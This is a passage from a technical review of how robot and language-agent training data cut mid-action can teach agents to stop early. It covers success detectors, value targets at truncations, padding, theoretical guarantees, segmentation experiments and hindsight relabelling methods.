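Early stops are especially harmful in this system because the robot returns its arm to a home position before starting the next subtask. If the arm left with its fingers only half closed around a cup, it would leave the cup behind, and every later subtask that needed the cup would fail.

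### Learning only from the places where windows end

In the worked example, the complete windows keep the agent from learning to stop at the half-closed positions, because each one passes through those positions and continues. Some methods discard this information. *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* uses only the final states of its segments to learn where a skill should end. It has no examples of states where the skill should continue, so the method draws a boundary around the final states and treats every state inside it as a place to stop.

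The boundary can exclude unusual final states, but the paper's setting allows it to exclude at most 10% of all final states. With the 100 invented windows, at least 20 of the 30 early endings would therefore fall inside, and the skill would always stop on reaching any of those states. The method also removes segments whose final state is rare, which would help if the cuts were spread over many states. The paper tests the method in a grid of four rooms. The skills it finds there end at or near the doorways, which is sensible, but the grid has no equivalent of a half-finished grasp.

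### The last frame as an example of success

Success detectors have a similar weakness. Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, introduced a method called LOReL that trains a classifier $R_\theta(s_0, s, l)$. The classifier receives an image of the initial state $s_0$, an image of the current state $s$ and an instruction $l$, and estimates whether the change between the images carries out the instruction. Training minimises

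$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s_0, s_T, l)\sim D}\bigl[\log R_\theta(s_0, s_T, l)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{(s'_0, s'_T, l')\sim N}\bigl[\log\bigl(1 - R_\theta(s'_0, s'_T, l')\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $D$ contains the first and last images of recordings with their own labels, and $N$ contains negative examples, in which the images do not match the instruction.

The method is designed for recordings of poor behaviour, including random movement, so the individual actions need not be sensible. But it assumes that going from the start of a recording to its end completes the labelled instruction, which is not true of a cut window.

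Nair and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by asking annotators to write only instructions that the robot had completed. If the robot came close to picking up a marker but failed, the label was supposed to be something like "reach to the marker" or "grasp next to the marker". Annotators seem to have followed this rule at least some of the time, since "grasp next to the marker" appears 25 times in the final data.

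LOReL takes many of its negative examples from recordings with other instructions, so a near miss labelled "grasp next to the marker" can serve as a negative example for "pick up the marker". If an annotator labels the near miss "pick up the marker" instead, the classifier gains a false example of success and loses a useful example of failure. LOReL also creates negative examples by swapping the first and last images of a recording, but these do not replace the lost example, because a reversed grasp looks quite different from an unfinished one.

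The effect of cut windows can be much larger here than with a stop label. If positive and negative examples are equally common in training, the best possible classifier gives a state the score

$$R = \frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-},$$

where $p_+$ is the share of positive examples that end in that state and $p_-$ is the share of negative examples that do. Suppose that 30% of the windows labelled "pick up the cup" end with the fingers half closed, as in the worked example, and that this is true of 2% of the negative examples. A half-closed grasp then scores 0.94 as a success, although no early step had a stop probability above 0.07. The difference arises because the classifier compares only the ends of recordings. The 70 complete windows all pass through a half-closed grasp, but they do not count as evidence that it is unfinished.

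LOReL also creates something like cut windows on purpose. Nair and colleagues had only 1,600 usable recordings of their real robot, each 50 steps long. To get more positive examples, they treated any image from the last quarter of a recording as a success, even though the robot might have completed the instruction only in the final few steps. Average success over five tasks was 66% with these extra examples and 32% without them.

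The extra data evidently helped more than the false positives hurt, but this result does not show that such examples would be harmless for picking up a cup. None of the five tasks used the gripper to grasp anything, and the success criteria were lenient. The drawer tasks required the robot to open the drawer only an inch at any point, and any movement of the stapler counted as success. There were only ten trials per task, and on the stapler task the robot did better without the extra examples, succeeding in seven trials instead of five.

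A false success affects behaviour only if something acts on it. LOReL plans with the classifier by predicting the images that different action sequences would lead to and choosing the sequence whose final image scores highest. If a half-closed grasp scores 0.94, the planner gains very little by lifting the cup. Every attempt in these tests lasted 30 steps, so the robot could not stop early, and a mistaken score would have left it hovering around the cup.

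In reinforcement learning, the detector's errors can carry over into the agent. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with learned detectors of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between a detector's accuracy and the resulting robot's performance. They also deliberately cut successful videos short, but labelled the shortened versions as partial progress. These versions could contain the same images as a cut window but have the opposite effect on the detector. *RoboJev* (2026), a vision-language model that judges whole attempts, similarly counts an unfinished attempt as a failure.

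### The cut as the end of the task

Value learning, which estimates the reward still to come, goes wrong if it treats a time limit as the end of the task. A hindsight label complicates this because it can also supply the reward. For example, one of the comparison methods in Nair and colleagues gives the last state of every recording a reward of 1 and treats that state as the end of the task.

Suppose that picking up the cup earns a reward of 1 at step 10, and that each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1% ($\gamma = 0.99$). An agent at step 7 will earn the reward three steps later, discounted for two of those steps, so the value of its state is $0.99^2$, or 0.98. If a window ends at step 7, the step that leads to that state has four possible targets.

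| Treatment of the cut | Calculation | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The task continues, and there is no reward yet | $0 + 0.99 \times 0.98$ | 0.97 |
| The task is over, and there is no reward | $0$ | 0 |
| The task is over, and the label supplies a reward | $1$ | 1 |
| The task continues, but the label supplies a reward | $1 + 0.99 \times 0.98$ | 1.97 |

The first target is correct. A target of 1 makes it slightly better to stop at step 7 than to finish at step 10, because the reward comes sooner. The last target counts the same success twice.

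This last case matters because an incomplete fix could cause it. Pardo and colleagues argue that the value of the next state should count whenever something other than the task itself ends a recording early, which would include the edge of a window. But in their experiments the reward comes from the environment and is correct. If a false label has added a reward at the cut, their correction makes the error larger unless someone also removes that reward.

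When some windows continue past a step and others end there, the estimate ends up near the average of their targets. With scattered cuts, 5 of the 85 windows that reach step 7 end there, and giving those five a target of 0 lowers the average from 0.97 to 0.91. With 60 cuts at step 7, the average falls to 0.39.

A lower value can change which goal an agent pursues, even if it doesn't make the agent stop. Pardo and colleagues trained agents in a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, and ended each episode after three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as the end of the task always headed for the nearest goal. With the corrected target, the agent learned to head for the 50-point goal, even from squares more than three steps away.

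Their experiment with a simulated one-legged robot is encouraging for training on short recordings. The robot practised hopping in episodes of only 200 steps, which could end in the middle of a hop. With the corrected target, it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. Another version, trained with a fixed time limit and told how much time remained, learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, and would have fallen over if the episode had continued.

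The correction works only if the agent can estimate what happens after the cut. The hopping robot could do so because its episodes covered the whole movement many times. If every window labelled "pick up the cup" ended at step 7, the data would contain no reward for a completed lift, and the agent could do little more than guess the value of a half-closed grasp.

### Padding that repeats the last action

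Many robot policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, instead of one action at a time. Near the end of a window there are not enough recorded actions left to fill a chunk. A common solution is padding with copies of the last one. For a chunk of $H$ actions that starts at step $t$, the targets are

$$\tilde a_{t+i} = a_{\min(t+i,\;e)}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, H-1.$$

Padding after a completed action teaches the robot to stay where it is, which is usually right, but padding after a cut can teach it to pause in the middle of the action. *Echo* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) mentions this risk when explaining its own use of padding.

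In a ten-action chunk that starts at step 4 of the worked example, the target for step 5 is a copied action in 5% of windows, because five of the 100 windows have already ended. The share rises to 15% for step 7 and 30% for step 10, so the false targets are concentrated towards the end of the chunk. A robot that carries out a whole chunk before looking again is more exposed to them than one that carries out two or three actions and then predicts a new chunk.

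A policy that learns the average of conflicting targets would make the movement at step 10 about 70% as large as it should be, while one that samples from them would usually make the full movement and occasionally hold still. Holding still is less final than a stop signal because the robot can still move at its next prediction. It remains stuck only if it keeps predicting no movement from the same position, which is likely if most windows end there.

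Padding a window with copies of an action keeps the hand in place if the action specifies a position, but if it specifies how far to move, the hand continues in the same direction. In that case, padding could teach the robot to overshoot. The gripper may behave differently from the arm, because repeating a "close" command lets half-closed fingers finish closing. Padding could therefore complete a grasp that the window cut off, but the robot would still not lift the cup.

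Someone who has the original recording can do better than copy the last action. *Learning from Incomplete Actions* (2026) addresses the related problem of recordings with missing or unreliable action labels. It compares holding the last pose, assuming a straight path across the gap, and leaving the gap out of training. The paper's own method leaves out the individual actions but trains the policy to produce the overall movement across the gap. This requires a reliable position after the gap, which a cut window lacks until someone retrieves it from the original recording.

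### Missing final actions

Even without a stop label, a reward or padding, a cut window leaves something out. In ordinary imitation learning, the policy $\pi$ learns to predict each recorded action from the current state and the instruction, by minimising

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{e} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, l).$$

The sum ends at step $e$, so the policy doesn't learn from this window that "pick up the cup" also involves later actions, but it doesn't learn anything false either. In the worked example, the policy has 100 examples of the action at step 4 and 70 of the action at step 10. If 100 examples are enough, 70 probably are too, so the cuts would do little harm.

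The problem becomes serious if nearly all windows for an instruction end at the same point. If none of them continues past step 7, the policy has to work out the rest of the grasp from other instructions, such as "lift the bowl". It may succeed, since the movements are similar. Window length also affects how much the policy learns from each window. Hoepner and colleagues point out that their training samples individual states together with their instructions, so long segments contribute more examples than short ones. With this sampling, a cut window has less influence than a complete one because it is shorter.

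The missing actions may still be in the dataset under another label. If the next window starts where the cut one ended and is labelled "put the cup on the shelf", the robot learns to finish the grasp as part of that instruction. A robot that carries out the two instructions in the recorded order might never fail. It would fail if someone asked it only to pick up the cup, or if it moved its arm away between instructions, as the robot in Yang and colleagues' paper does.

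Robots sometimes leave out the decisive step of an action. *Completion Aware Guidance for World Action Models* (2026) describes policies that generate both a video of what is about to happen and the actions to carry it out. The video and actions can be consistent with each other and look plausible at every moment, yet omit the change that would complete the current phase of the task. A policy that had never learned the final actions would be expected to fail this way, but the paper does not trace the failure to cut windows, and there could be other causes.

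A policy trained only to predict actions, with no stop output, cannot learn an explicit early stop from these windows. Such policies tend to keep acting after they reach the goal, and *From Knowing to Doing Precisely* (2026) adds a success detector to stop them. The detector can make the agent stop early if it was trained on the last frames of cut windows as examples of success.

### What the theory of hindsight instructions guarantees

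Misra and colleagues prove a guarantee for the interactive form of hindsight labelling. In round $t$ of $T$, the agent receives an instruction $x_t$ and a context $s_t$, such as the layout of a house, and produces a response $y_t$, such as a route through the house. They assume that the teacher draws each description from a fixed probability distribution $\mathbb{P}(x \mid y, s)$.

To measure how well the agent does, the analysis uses a reward that the agent never sees. This is $\mathbb{P}(x_t \mid y_t, s_t)$, the probability that the teacher would describe the agent's response with the instruction it was given. The agent's regret is the total amount by which it falls short of the best possible responses:

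$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\max_{y}\,\mathbb{P}(x_t \mid y, s_t) - \mathbb{P}(x_t \mid y_t, s_t)\Bigr).$$

Without further assumptions, learning can be impractically slow. If there are $K$ possible responses, for any learning method there is a situation in which expected regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{KT}$. In the proof, the teacher describes all responses in the same way, except that one receives a certain description slightly more often. The agent has to try many responses to find it. With four possible moves at each step, a ten-step route gives about a million possible responses.

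Misra and colleagues therefore assume that the teacher's probabilities have a simple structure, $\mathbb{P}(x \mid y, s) = f^\star(x)^\top g^\star(y, s)$, where $f^\star$ and $g^\star$ turn instructions and responses into lists of $d$ numbers. The agent is given $g^\star$ and must learn $f^\star$, which belongs to a known class of functions. Their algorithm, LORIL, chooses the response with the highest estimated probability plus a bonus for uncertainty, so it also tries unfamiliar responses. Its regret grows with $\sqrt{dT}$, apart from logarithmic and constant factors, and does not depend on the number of possible responses. In a test with images where the assumed structure did not hold, its regret was still 4.8% lower than that of the next best method.

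The teacher's descriptions don't have to be true for these assumptions to hold. Suppose the teacher describes a completed lift as "pick up the cup" 60% of the time and a half-closed grasp that way 30% of the time. The best response is still to lift the cup, and an agent that stops early does worse by 0.3 in every round. The false labels do no lasting harm because the teacher gives the label to the correct behaviour more often.

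But if the teacher used the phrase for 80% of half-closed grasps and 60% of completed lifts, the best response by this measure would be to stop with the fingers half closed. An agent could achieve zero regret without picking up a cup. The theorem would still hold, because it defines success as whatever the teacher is most likely to describe with the instruction. Nguyen and colleagues rule this out by requiring the teacher's descriptions to be close to those that fit an ideal agent.

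Cut windows can also subtly violate the assumption that the teacher's description depends only on the response and the context. An annotator who has watched past the end of the window may write "pick up the cup" because the lift comes next, so the label depends on something outside the window. This makes no difference as long as similar windows continue in similar ways, but the distribution of labels would change if new operators dropped the cup more often.

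The assumption about $g^\star$ is also demanding. If $g^\star$ produces the same numbers for a half-closed grasp and a completed lift, the agent must give any description the same probability for both, and a teacher who distinguishes between them does not fit the model. Misra and colleagues learned $g^\star$ in their image experiment by training a network to compress and reconstruct pictures. Such a network could easily lose small differences in the position of a robot's fingers.

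More basically, the guarantee applies only to an agent that chooses its own responses and receives a description of each one. LORIL's uncertainty bonus would eventually lead such an agent to try a full lift, and it could then learn that the teacher uses "pick up the cup" more often for a full lift than for a half-closed grasp. An agent trained on a fixed collection of windows cannot try a new response and have it described, so the guarantee does not extend to datasets cut from operators' recordings, even if every label is true.

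## Experiments that train agents on badly cut recordings

Nobody seems to have trained agents on sets of windows that differ only in how many end too early, and then recorded when the agents stop. Hoepner and colleagues ran the nearest experiment with labelled windows. They started with a small set of segments that had correct boundaries and instructions, enlarged it in several ways with material from unlabelled recordings, and trained an agent by imitation on each version.

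The experiments used two simulated environments. In BabyAI, a grid world, the agent has to go to the object named in the instruction, such as a red key, while ignoring the other objects. A scripted bot produced the recordings by solving ten such tasks in a row, which took it between 11 and 71 steps in total. In tests, the agent succeeds if it solves the task within 25 steps. In CALVIN, a robot arm moves blocks, opens and closes doors and switches lights on a table. People operated the arm for thousands of steps at a time, and annotators labelled segments of 32 to 64 steps. In tests, the agent receives five instructions in a row, and its score is the number it completes before its first failure, averaged over 1,000 sequences.

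The researchers kept 10% of the labelled segments in BabyAI and 25% in CALVIN, then added new segments to restore the set to its original size. Random windows had lengths drawn uniformly between those of the shortest and longest labelled segments. A video classifier trained on the kept segments labelled the random windows and, for comparison, segments with the true boundaries. When the boundaries were correct, it chose the right instruction about 92% of the time in BabyAI and 95% in CALVIN.

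| Training data | BabyAI, success rate | CALVIN, instructions completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Small labelled set | 54.4% | 1.230 |
| Small set plus random windows | 5.3% | 1.169 |
| Small set plus Play Segmentation | 70.2% | 1.477 |
| Small set plus true segments | 84.3% | 1.679 |
| All the original labels | 90.7% | 1.698 |

The figures are averages over eight training runs in BabyAI and four in CALVIN. In BabyAI, adding random windows eliminated nearly all of the performance the agent reached when trained on the small set alone. In CALVIN, the drop from 1.230 to 1.169 is small enough that Hoepner and colleagues describe performance as unchanged.

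The true segments have correct boundaries but labels from the classifier, so they isolate the effect of labelling errors. In BabyAI, these errors lowered performance by about six percentage points. The classifier probably made many more errors on random windows, because it was trained only on windows with correct starts and ends.

### How Play Segmentation chooses its cuts

Play Segmentation, the method Hoepner and colleagues propose, learns to find boundaries from the small labelled set. One part of the model assigns an instruction to a segment. Another part estimates the probability that a possible segment ends at the current step, using the recording from the segment's start up to that step.

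This boundary model trains on the labelled segments as positive examples and on copies that the researchers have shortened, lengthened or shifted as negative examples. For example, if the original shows a robot picking up a cup, a copy might end with the fingers half closed. The researchers keep these copies out of the agent's training data. The part that names instructions trains only on the correct segments, since the distorted copies have no correct instruction.

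Let $p(i,t)$ be the estimated probability that a segment starting at step $i$ ends at step $t$. The probability that it runs exactly from $i$ to $j$ is then

$$q(i,j) = p(i,j)\prod_{t=i}^{j-1}\bigl(1 - p(i,t)\bigr).$$

This has the same form as a skill with termination condition $\beta$. Play Segmentation is in effect a learned stopping rule for recordings.

A long recording has far too many possible divisions to compare one by one. Dynamic programming avoids this by building the best division of the whole recording from the best divisions of its earlier parts. If $S(j)$ is the score of the best division of the first $j$ steps, with $S(0) = 0$, then

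$$S(j) = \max_{1 \le i \le j}\bigl[S(i-1) + \log q(i,j)\bigr].$$

For each step $j$, the algorithm tries every possible start $i$ for the last segment and keeps the best.

An invented example shows why it helps to score the whole recording. Suppose a robot lifts a cup in steps 1 to 4 and opens a drawer in steps 5 and 6. At step 3 the fingers have closed but the cup is still on the table. The boundary model gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8 that the first segment ends at steps 1 to 4, each assuming it has not ended earlier. On the first segment alone, the correct cut at step 4 has a probability of 0.51 and the early cut at step 3 has 0.27, so the correct cut is only about twice as likely. But cutting at step 3 also puts the lift in the drawer segment. If the model gives the drawer segment a probability of 0.72 without the lift and 0.16 with it, the totals for the whole recording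 are 0.36 and 0.04, and the correct cut is more than eight times as likely.

The amount of computation grows with the cube of the recording's length, so the researchers divide long recordings into blocks. A block can also end in the middle of an action. If the model predicts that the last segment in a block is probably unfinished, the next block starts at the beginning of that segment.

In BabyAI, where the true boundaries are available, 82.6% of the boundaries Play Segmentation placed were correct, and it found 62.7% of all true boundaries. It was therefore more likely to join neighbouring actions than to split one in two. Only 51.6% of its labels matched the annotations. These figures are lower bounds, because the bot sometimes completed an instruction that the annotations do not mention, for example by passing a yellow ball on its way to a red key. Despite these apparent errors, the added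 segments helped the agent more than raising the share of original labels from 10% to 25%, which gave a success rate of 64.5%.

Hoepner and colleagues also adapted two video models, UnLoc and TriDet, to crop a single action out of a larger window. In BabyAI, only 28.3% of UnLoc's boundaries and 33.8% of TriDet's were correct, and about a third of the labels from each were right. Agents trained with UnLoc's segments still succeeded 58.3% of the time, slightly more than with the small set alone, while TriDet's segments lowered success to 26.1%. The researchers attribute UnLoc's weak effect to its short segments, which had little weight in training.

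Cropping worked better in CALVIN, where TriDet's segments raised the score to 1.394 and UnLoc's to 1.315. Play Segmentation reached 1.477, above the 1.411 from half of the original labels. It still scored lower than the true segments, possibly because it found many segments for some tasks and few for others. Tasks that gained more segments also tended to improve more.

### Why random windows did more damage in BabyAI

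Hoepner and colleagues think the damage was greater in BabyAI because its segments vary more in length. A random window there is less likely to match a single completed instruction. In CALVIN, the longest segment is only twice as long as the shortest, so a random window usually covers at most one instruction and some frames from its neighbours.

If this is right, the two environments also tested different faults. The BabyAI bot solved ten tasks in at most 71 steps, or about seven per task, so a window as long as the longest task would often span several shorter ones. An agent trained on such a window might see the instruction "go to the red key" paired with a route that visits two other objects first. It could learn to head for the wrong objects, and would then fail without stopping early.

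CALVIN's windows are about as long as its actions, so a misplaced window will often cut off one end of the action, and perhaps half of the time that end will be the finish. This makes CALVIN the better test of windows that end mid-action, and random windows did little harm there.

Other differences could also have protected the CALVIN agent. Random windows made up 75% of its labelled segments, compared with 90% in BabyAI. It used Lynch and Sermanet's training method, which can learn from goal images as well as instructions. For CALVIN, the researchers also describe discarding segments when the classifier was unsure of the label. On their project page, *Play Segmentation*, they call this filter important for avoiding wrong labels.

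The experiment cannot separate early cuts from overruns, windows with several actions, or wrong labels, since a single random window can have all of these faults. The classifier makes early cuts worse because it must choose from a fixed list of instructions. If a window ends two steps before the agent reaches the red key, the classifier cannot label it "move towards the red key", and the closest available label is the one for the completed task.

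Neither score shows whether an agent stopped early. In BabyAI, an agent that halts one square short of the key gets the same result as one that spends all 25 steps walking in circles. The fall to 5.3% is strong evidence that badly chosen windows can ruin an agent's performance, but weak evidence about early stops.

### Random windows that produced useful agents

Lynch and Sermanet had people label 10,000 random windows. The resulting agent completed 68.6% of single instructions across 18 simulated tasks and 52.1% of four-instruction sequences. With a pretrained language model to interpret the instructions, the figures rose to 74.1% and 61.8%.

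They also trained an agent on goal images alone, so its training included no cut windows. If false labels had done much harm, this agent should have clearly outperformed the one that followed instructions. It scored 66.4% on single tasks and 53.0% on sequences of four, both within the margin of error of the instruction-following agent's scores.

In another comparison, an agent trained on 100 complete, labelled demonstrations of each of the 18 tasks succeeded only 20.0% of the time. An agent trained on windows from play recordings of the same total duration, about an hour and a half, succeeded 47.1% of the time. The play recordings also contain more varied behaviour, and the second agent also learned from goal images, so the boundaries were not the only difference. Still, correct endings were clearly not enough to produce a good agent, and the second agent did better even though its windows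 ended at random points.

Part of the contrast with BabyAI probably comes from the labels. When a window showed only part of an action, people often described a smaller action instead. The paper's sample of training instructions includes "reach for the green button", "go grasp the door handle" and "slightly close your hand". All of these can accurately describe a window that ends before the button is pressed or the door moves.

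The labelled windows also had a limited role in training, because there were about ten million windows with goal images, roughly a thousand for every window with an instruction. The agent could therefore learn how to finish a grasp from the goal images. A false label might connect the phrase "pick up the block" with the wrong goal, but it could hardly stop the agent from learning the movements needed to pick one up.

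The test was also unlikely to reveal early stops. The agent keeps producing actions until a person gives a new instruction or time runs out, so it cannot explicitly signal that a task is finished. In one failure that Lynch and Sermanet describe, the agent makes several attempts at a task and runs out of time. A learned early stop would have to take a less obvious form, such as hovering near the block.

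### Treating a cut as the end of the task

*SegBench-GC* (Shams, 2026) isolates one of the faults from the previous section, in which training treats the edge of a window as the end of the task. Its agents learn from fixed recordings, without language, to reach whatever goal state they are given. The experiments change the treatment of the cuts but keep the recorded steps, the choice of goals and the training settings the same.

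The agents learn from multi-step targets, each of which is the sum of the rewards over several recorded steps plus the estimated value of the state at the end of them. Shams inserted artificial cuts into the recordings, and the sum has to end early at a cut. In the control condition, called continuation-valid targets (CVT), the target still includes the estimated value of the state just after the cut. This is the standard correction for truncation that Pardo and colleagues recommend. In the "naive" condition, the target leaves that value out, as if the task had ended.

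| Environment | No artificial cuts | Cuts treated as truncations (CVT) | Cuts treated as the end of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 50.5% | 39.1% | 19.1% |
| Puzzle-4x5 | 47.2% | 58.5% | 0.27% |

In PointMaze, the agent moves a point through a maze. Each dataset was cut in 35,000 places, about 3.5% of those possible. Shams trained three agents on each of three random arrangements of the cuts. To check the result with a learning method from other researchers, Shams used Puzzle-4x5, in which a robot arm presses buttons on a grid. This test had the same density of cuts but only one arrangement, again with three training runs.

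The error made the cuts look attractive. In PointMaze, the reward is negative until the agent reaches its goal, so an unfinished state normally has a negative value. Leaving this value out raises the target. If the cut comes after $k$ steps, in state $s_{t+k}$, and the goal is $g$, the difference is

$$y_{\text{naive}} - y_{\text{CVT}} = -\gamma^k V(s_{t+k}, g).$$

Shams computed the targets with and without the value of later steps, using the same recorded steps, and found that leaving it out raised 99.8% of the affected targets, by an average of 39 points. If every step cost one point, that would be the discounted cost of about 50 further steps, which the cut removes from the target just as reaching the goal would.

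In the earlier cup example, the robot earned a positive reward for the lift, so the same mistake made a half-closed grasp look worthless. When an agent instead receives a negative reward for each step, an unfinished state can look like success even without a false label.

The positions of the cuts also made a large difference. Average success in PointMaze under the naive treatment was 20.5%, 31.9% and 4.8% for the three arrangements, although all three had the same number of cuts at random places. With CVT, the averages stayed between 35.5% and 42.3%. Scattered cuts did little harm to the invented agent that stopped only above a threshold, but they can be very damaging in value learning.

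A cut affects every multi-step target that would have crossed it, so longer targets are more likely to be affected. In PointMaze, where targets covered one to eight steps, cuts affected 9.6% of the targets that Shams sampled. In Puzzle-4x5, where targets covered up to 25 steps, cuts affected 45% of a test batch. This may explain why success in Puzzle-4x5 fell almost to zero, though the two environments and learning methods also differ in other ways. A method with one-step targets was unaffected because it never uses the artificial boundaries.

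It is less clear whether cuts lower performance when they are handled correctly. CVT did worse than uncut data overall in PointMaze, but only because of two of the three training runs. In the other run, CVT averaged 33.2% over the three arrangements of cuts, against 32.8% without cuts. In Puzzle-4x5, CVT did better than uncut data in all three runs, but Shams does not interpret this as a real advantage. The difference between CVT and the naive treatment is much more reliable. Averaged over the arrangements, it was at least 13.9 points in every PointMaze run and at least 42.4 points in every Puzzle-4x5 run.

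CVT works only if the recording includes the state after the cut and that state belongs to the same continuing process. Shams tested two learning methods with randomly placed artificial cuts, and suggests further tests on datasets fragmented for other reasons. The experiments measure whether an agent reaches its goal, not whether it halts at states that resemble a cut. If a window were falsely labelled "pick up the cup", CVT would correct how the learning method treats the end of the window, but would not remove any reward the label supplied.

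### Demonstrations with the ending removed

The closest experiment on a real robot is by Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Forward & Reverse Skills from a Single Unfinished Demonstration*. They recorded one demonstration each of inserting a peg, inserting a battery, opening a lock and tightening a screw, then cut each recording short at a point where the parts were still in contact. They compared robots that learned from the complete recordings with robots that learned from the shortened ones.

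One of their comparison methods reproduces the recorded movement. It succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with complete demonstrations and 2 of 20 with shortened ones, because the robot stopped where the demonstration had stopped. With the shortened demonstrations, it failed every trial involving the peg, the battery or the lock. When the same method played the movement backwards, for instance to pull the peg out, it succeeded in 14 trials with complete demonstrations and 15 with shortened ones. The failures were therefore caused by the missing ending, not by a general loss of quality from shorter recordings.

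Hu and colleagues' own method succeeded in 20 of 20 trials with complete demonstrations and 18 of 20 with shortened ones. It infers the direction in which the parts can slide or turn and moves the robot that way until resistance has kept the robot almost still for some time. The recorded endpoint helps set the speed but does not determine when the robot stops. The demonstration must show at least part of every necessary movement, so a recording that ended before the key began to turn would not be enough.

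In this experiment, a cut recording directly caused the robot to stop early. The case is extreme because the robot had only one demonstration, which was cut, and because a method that replays a movement copies its length by design. An agent trained on thousands of windows might learn to finish from the complete ones, but this experiment cannot show how many complete windows it would need.

In *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023) removed between 5% and 50% of the steps from recordings of simulated walking robots, in experiments that did not involve language. Two earlier imitation methods often broke down as their value estimates grew without limit, while the researchers' simpler method remained largely stable. The gaps were spread throughout the recordings, whereas a cut window lacks only its ending, and the researchers reported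 reward but not when the agents stopped.

The simpler method gives an action more weight if expert-like states follow it. When a recording ends, the method repeats the recording's last state indefinitely. This makes sense if that state is the goal, but if the recording ended with a half-closed grasp that looked expert-like, every action leading up to it would receive too much credit.

The start of a segment matters as well. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot policy trained on short segments of physical contact that began from many positions near the object. A general-purpose AI agent moved the gripper close to the object and then handed control to the policy. The system succeeded in 98.4% of trials in randomised simulated scenes, compared with 72.0% for the best earlier system, which used a policy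 trained on whole tasks. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the boundaries may not account for all of the gain. An early stop would do limited damage in this system because the agent checks the result after each short call to the policy and can try again.

### The experiment that is still missing

A direct test would vary only the share of windows that end too early. It could start with segments that end exactly when the labelled action is complete. The researchers would then move the end earlier in a chosen share of them, say 0%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and keep the labels. Hoepner and colleagues already produce shortened segments like these for Play Segmentation, so the main change would be to train the agent on them.

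Shortening a window also removes examples of how to finish the action, so the test needs a second group of agents trained on the same shortened windows but with accurate labels, such as "reach for the cup and begin to grip". If both groups were equally likely to stop early when told to pick up the cup, the false labels could not be the cause. Both groups should train for the same total number of steps.

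Experimenters should scatter the cuts in some versions of the dataset and concentrate them at one recognisable moment in others, such as when the fingers begin to close. If the worked example in the previous section is right, this difference should affect an agent with a stopping threshold far more than one that samples from its stop probabilities. Experimenters could also train success detectors and agents with no stop output on the same datasets, to see which of them the cuts affect.

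Experiments could begin in BabyAI, which takes little compute. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) used tasks of this kind with a special "Done" action, which clearly records when the agent treats a task as finished. Whether "Done" ends the training episode has to stay fixed throughout an experiment, because in that paper success on a task of picking up objects was 99.2% when it did and 47.3% when it did not. A grid world has few half-finished states, though, because picking something up takes a single action. Testing a half-closed grasp would require a robot simulator such as CALVIN.

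The main measurement would be the time between the action's completion and the agent's stop, with stops before completion counted separately. Each agent should also repeat the test with an oracle stop signal, which the simulator sends when the action is complete and which replaces the agent's own. An agent that succeeds only with the oracle can carry out the whole action but ends it too soon. If an agent fails even with the oracle, it may not have learned the final movements because the training windows cut them off.

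Such an experiment would need many training runs for each share of cut windows, because results can vary widely between runs. When Hoepner and colleagues trained agents on TriDet's badly cut segments, success rates had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across eight runs. The error from a limited number of test episodes is smaller. With 512 episodes, the number they used in BabyAI, an early-stop rate of 30% has a standard error of two points.

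## Methods that keep unfinished segments from teaching a stop

Developers can deal with an unfinished segment when they write its label or when they turn it into training targets. Checking the label helps with every training method, because a half-closed grasp is then never labelled "pick up the cup" if the check is correct. However, a person or model has to judge whether the action is complete, and both make mistakes. Rules for the training targets can work with less information, often just the reason a segment ends.

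### Listing only the goals an agent achieved

*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies hindsight labels to language models that act in text-based environments. In its method, Hindsight Supervised Learning, a small language model attempts a task, and a larger model reads the complete log and lists every goal the small model achieved. If the list is empty, the researchers discard the log. Otherwise, each goal becomes the label of a segment that runs from the start of the log to the step where the small model first achieved it.

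The label therefore determines where the segment ends, whereas a random window is cut before anyone labels it. If the larger model identifies the right goal and the right step, the segment ends exactly when the goal is completed. For the coding agent, "change the name in the definition" would be added to the list as soon as the definition changed, but "rename the function" would be added only after the last caller changed.

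The larger model also marks which actions contributed to the new goal. A loss mask, which is a rule that excludes chosen positions from the training objective, removes the others. With $z_t = 1$ for a relevant action and $0$ for an irrelevant one, the agent minimises

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t, l),$$

where $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done up to step $t$, and $T$ is the length of the segment. This mask removes detours, but it does nothing about a segment that ends too early.

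On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the relabelled segments raised success from 82.1% to 93.6% in familiar rooms and from 78.4% to 97.8% in unfamiliar ones, compared with training on demonstrations alone. The gains were smaller where agents have fewer chances to achieve something by accident. Success on a crafting benchmark rose from 70.0% to 75.1%, and the score on a shopping benchmark rose from 63.8 to 67.0.

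Li and colleagues checked 200 of the new labels by hand and found 180 correct. The one error they show in detail comes from a segment that ends mid-action. The label is "put a cool tomato in fridge", but the segment ends when the agent has cooled the tomato using the fridge, without ever putting it inside. At most 10% of the labels in the sample named an unfinished action, but the exact share is unknown because the paper breaks accuracy down by type of goal, not type of error. Since the method adds no stop label, a segment like this would mainly deprive the agent of an example of the last action.

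Even correct labels can leave an agent weak at finishing longer tasks. In a version trained with 800 demonstrations, the relabelled data contained about twice as many segments about placing one object as about placing two, since an agent cannot place two objects without first placing one. That agent always succeeded with one object but did notably worse with two. To counter such imbalances, the researchers sample each segment with weight $(n/T)^{0.8}\,n$, where $n$ is the number of relevant actions and $T$ is the total number of actions. A segment of three actions, all relevant, gets a weight of 3, while one with 12 relevant actions out of 16 gets 9.5. Without these weights, success in unfamiliar rooms fell from 97.8% to 93.3%.

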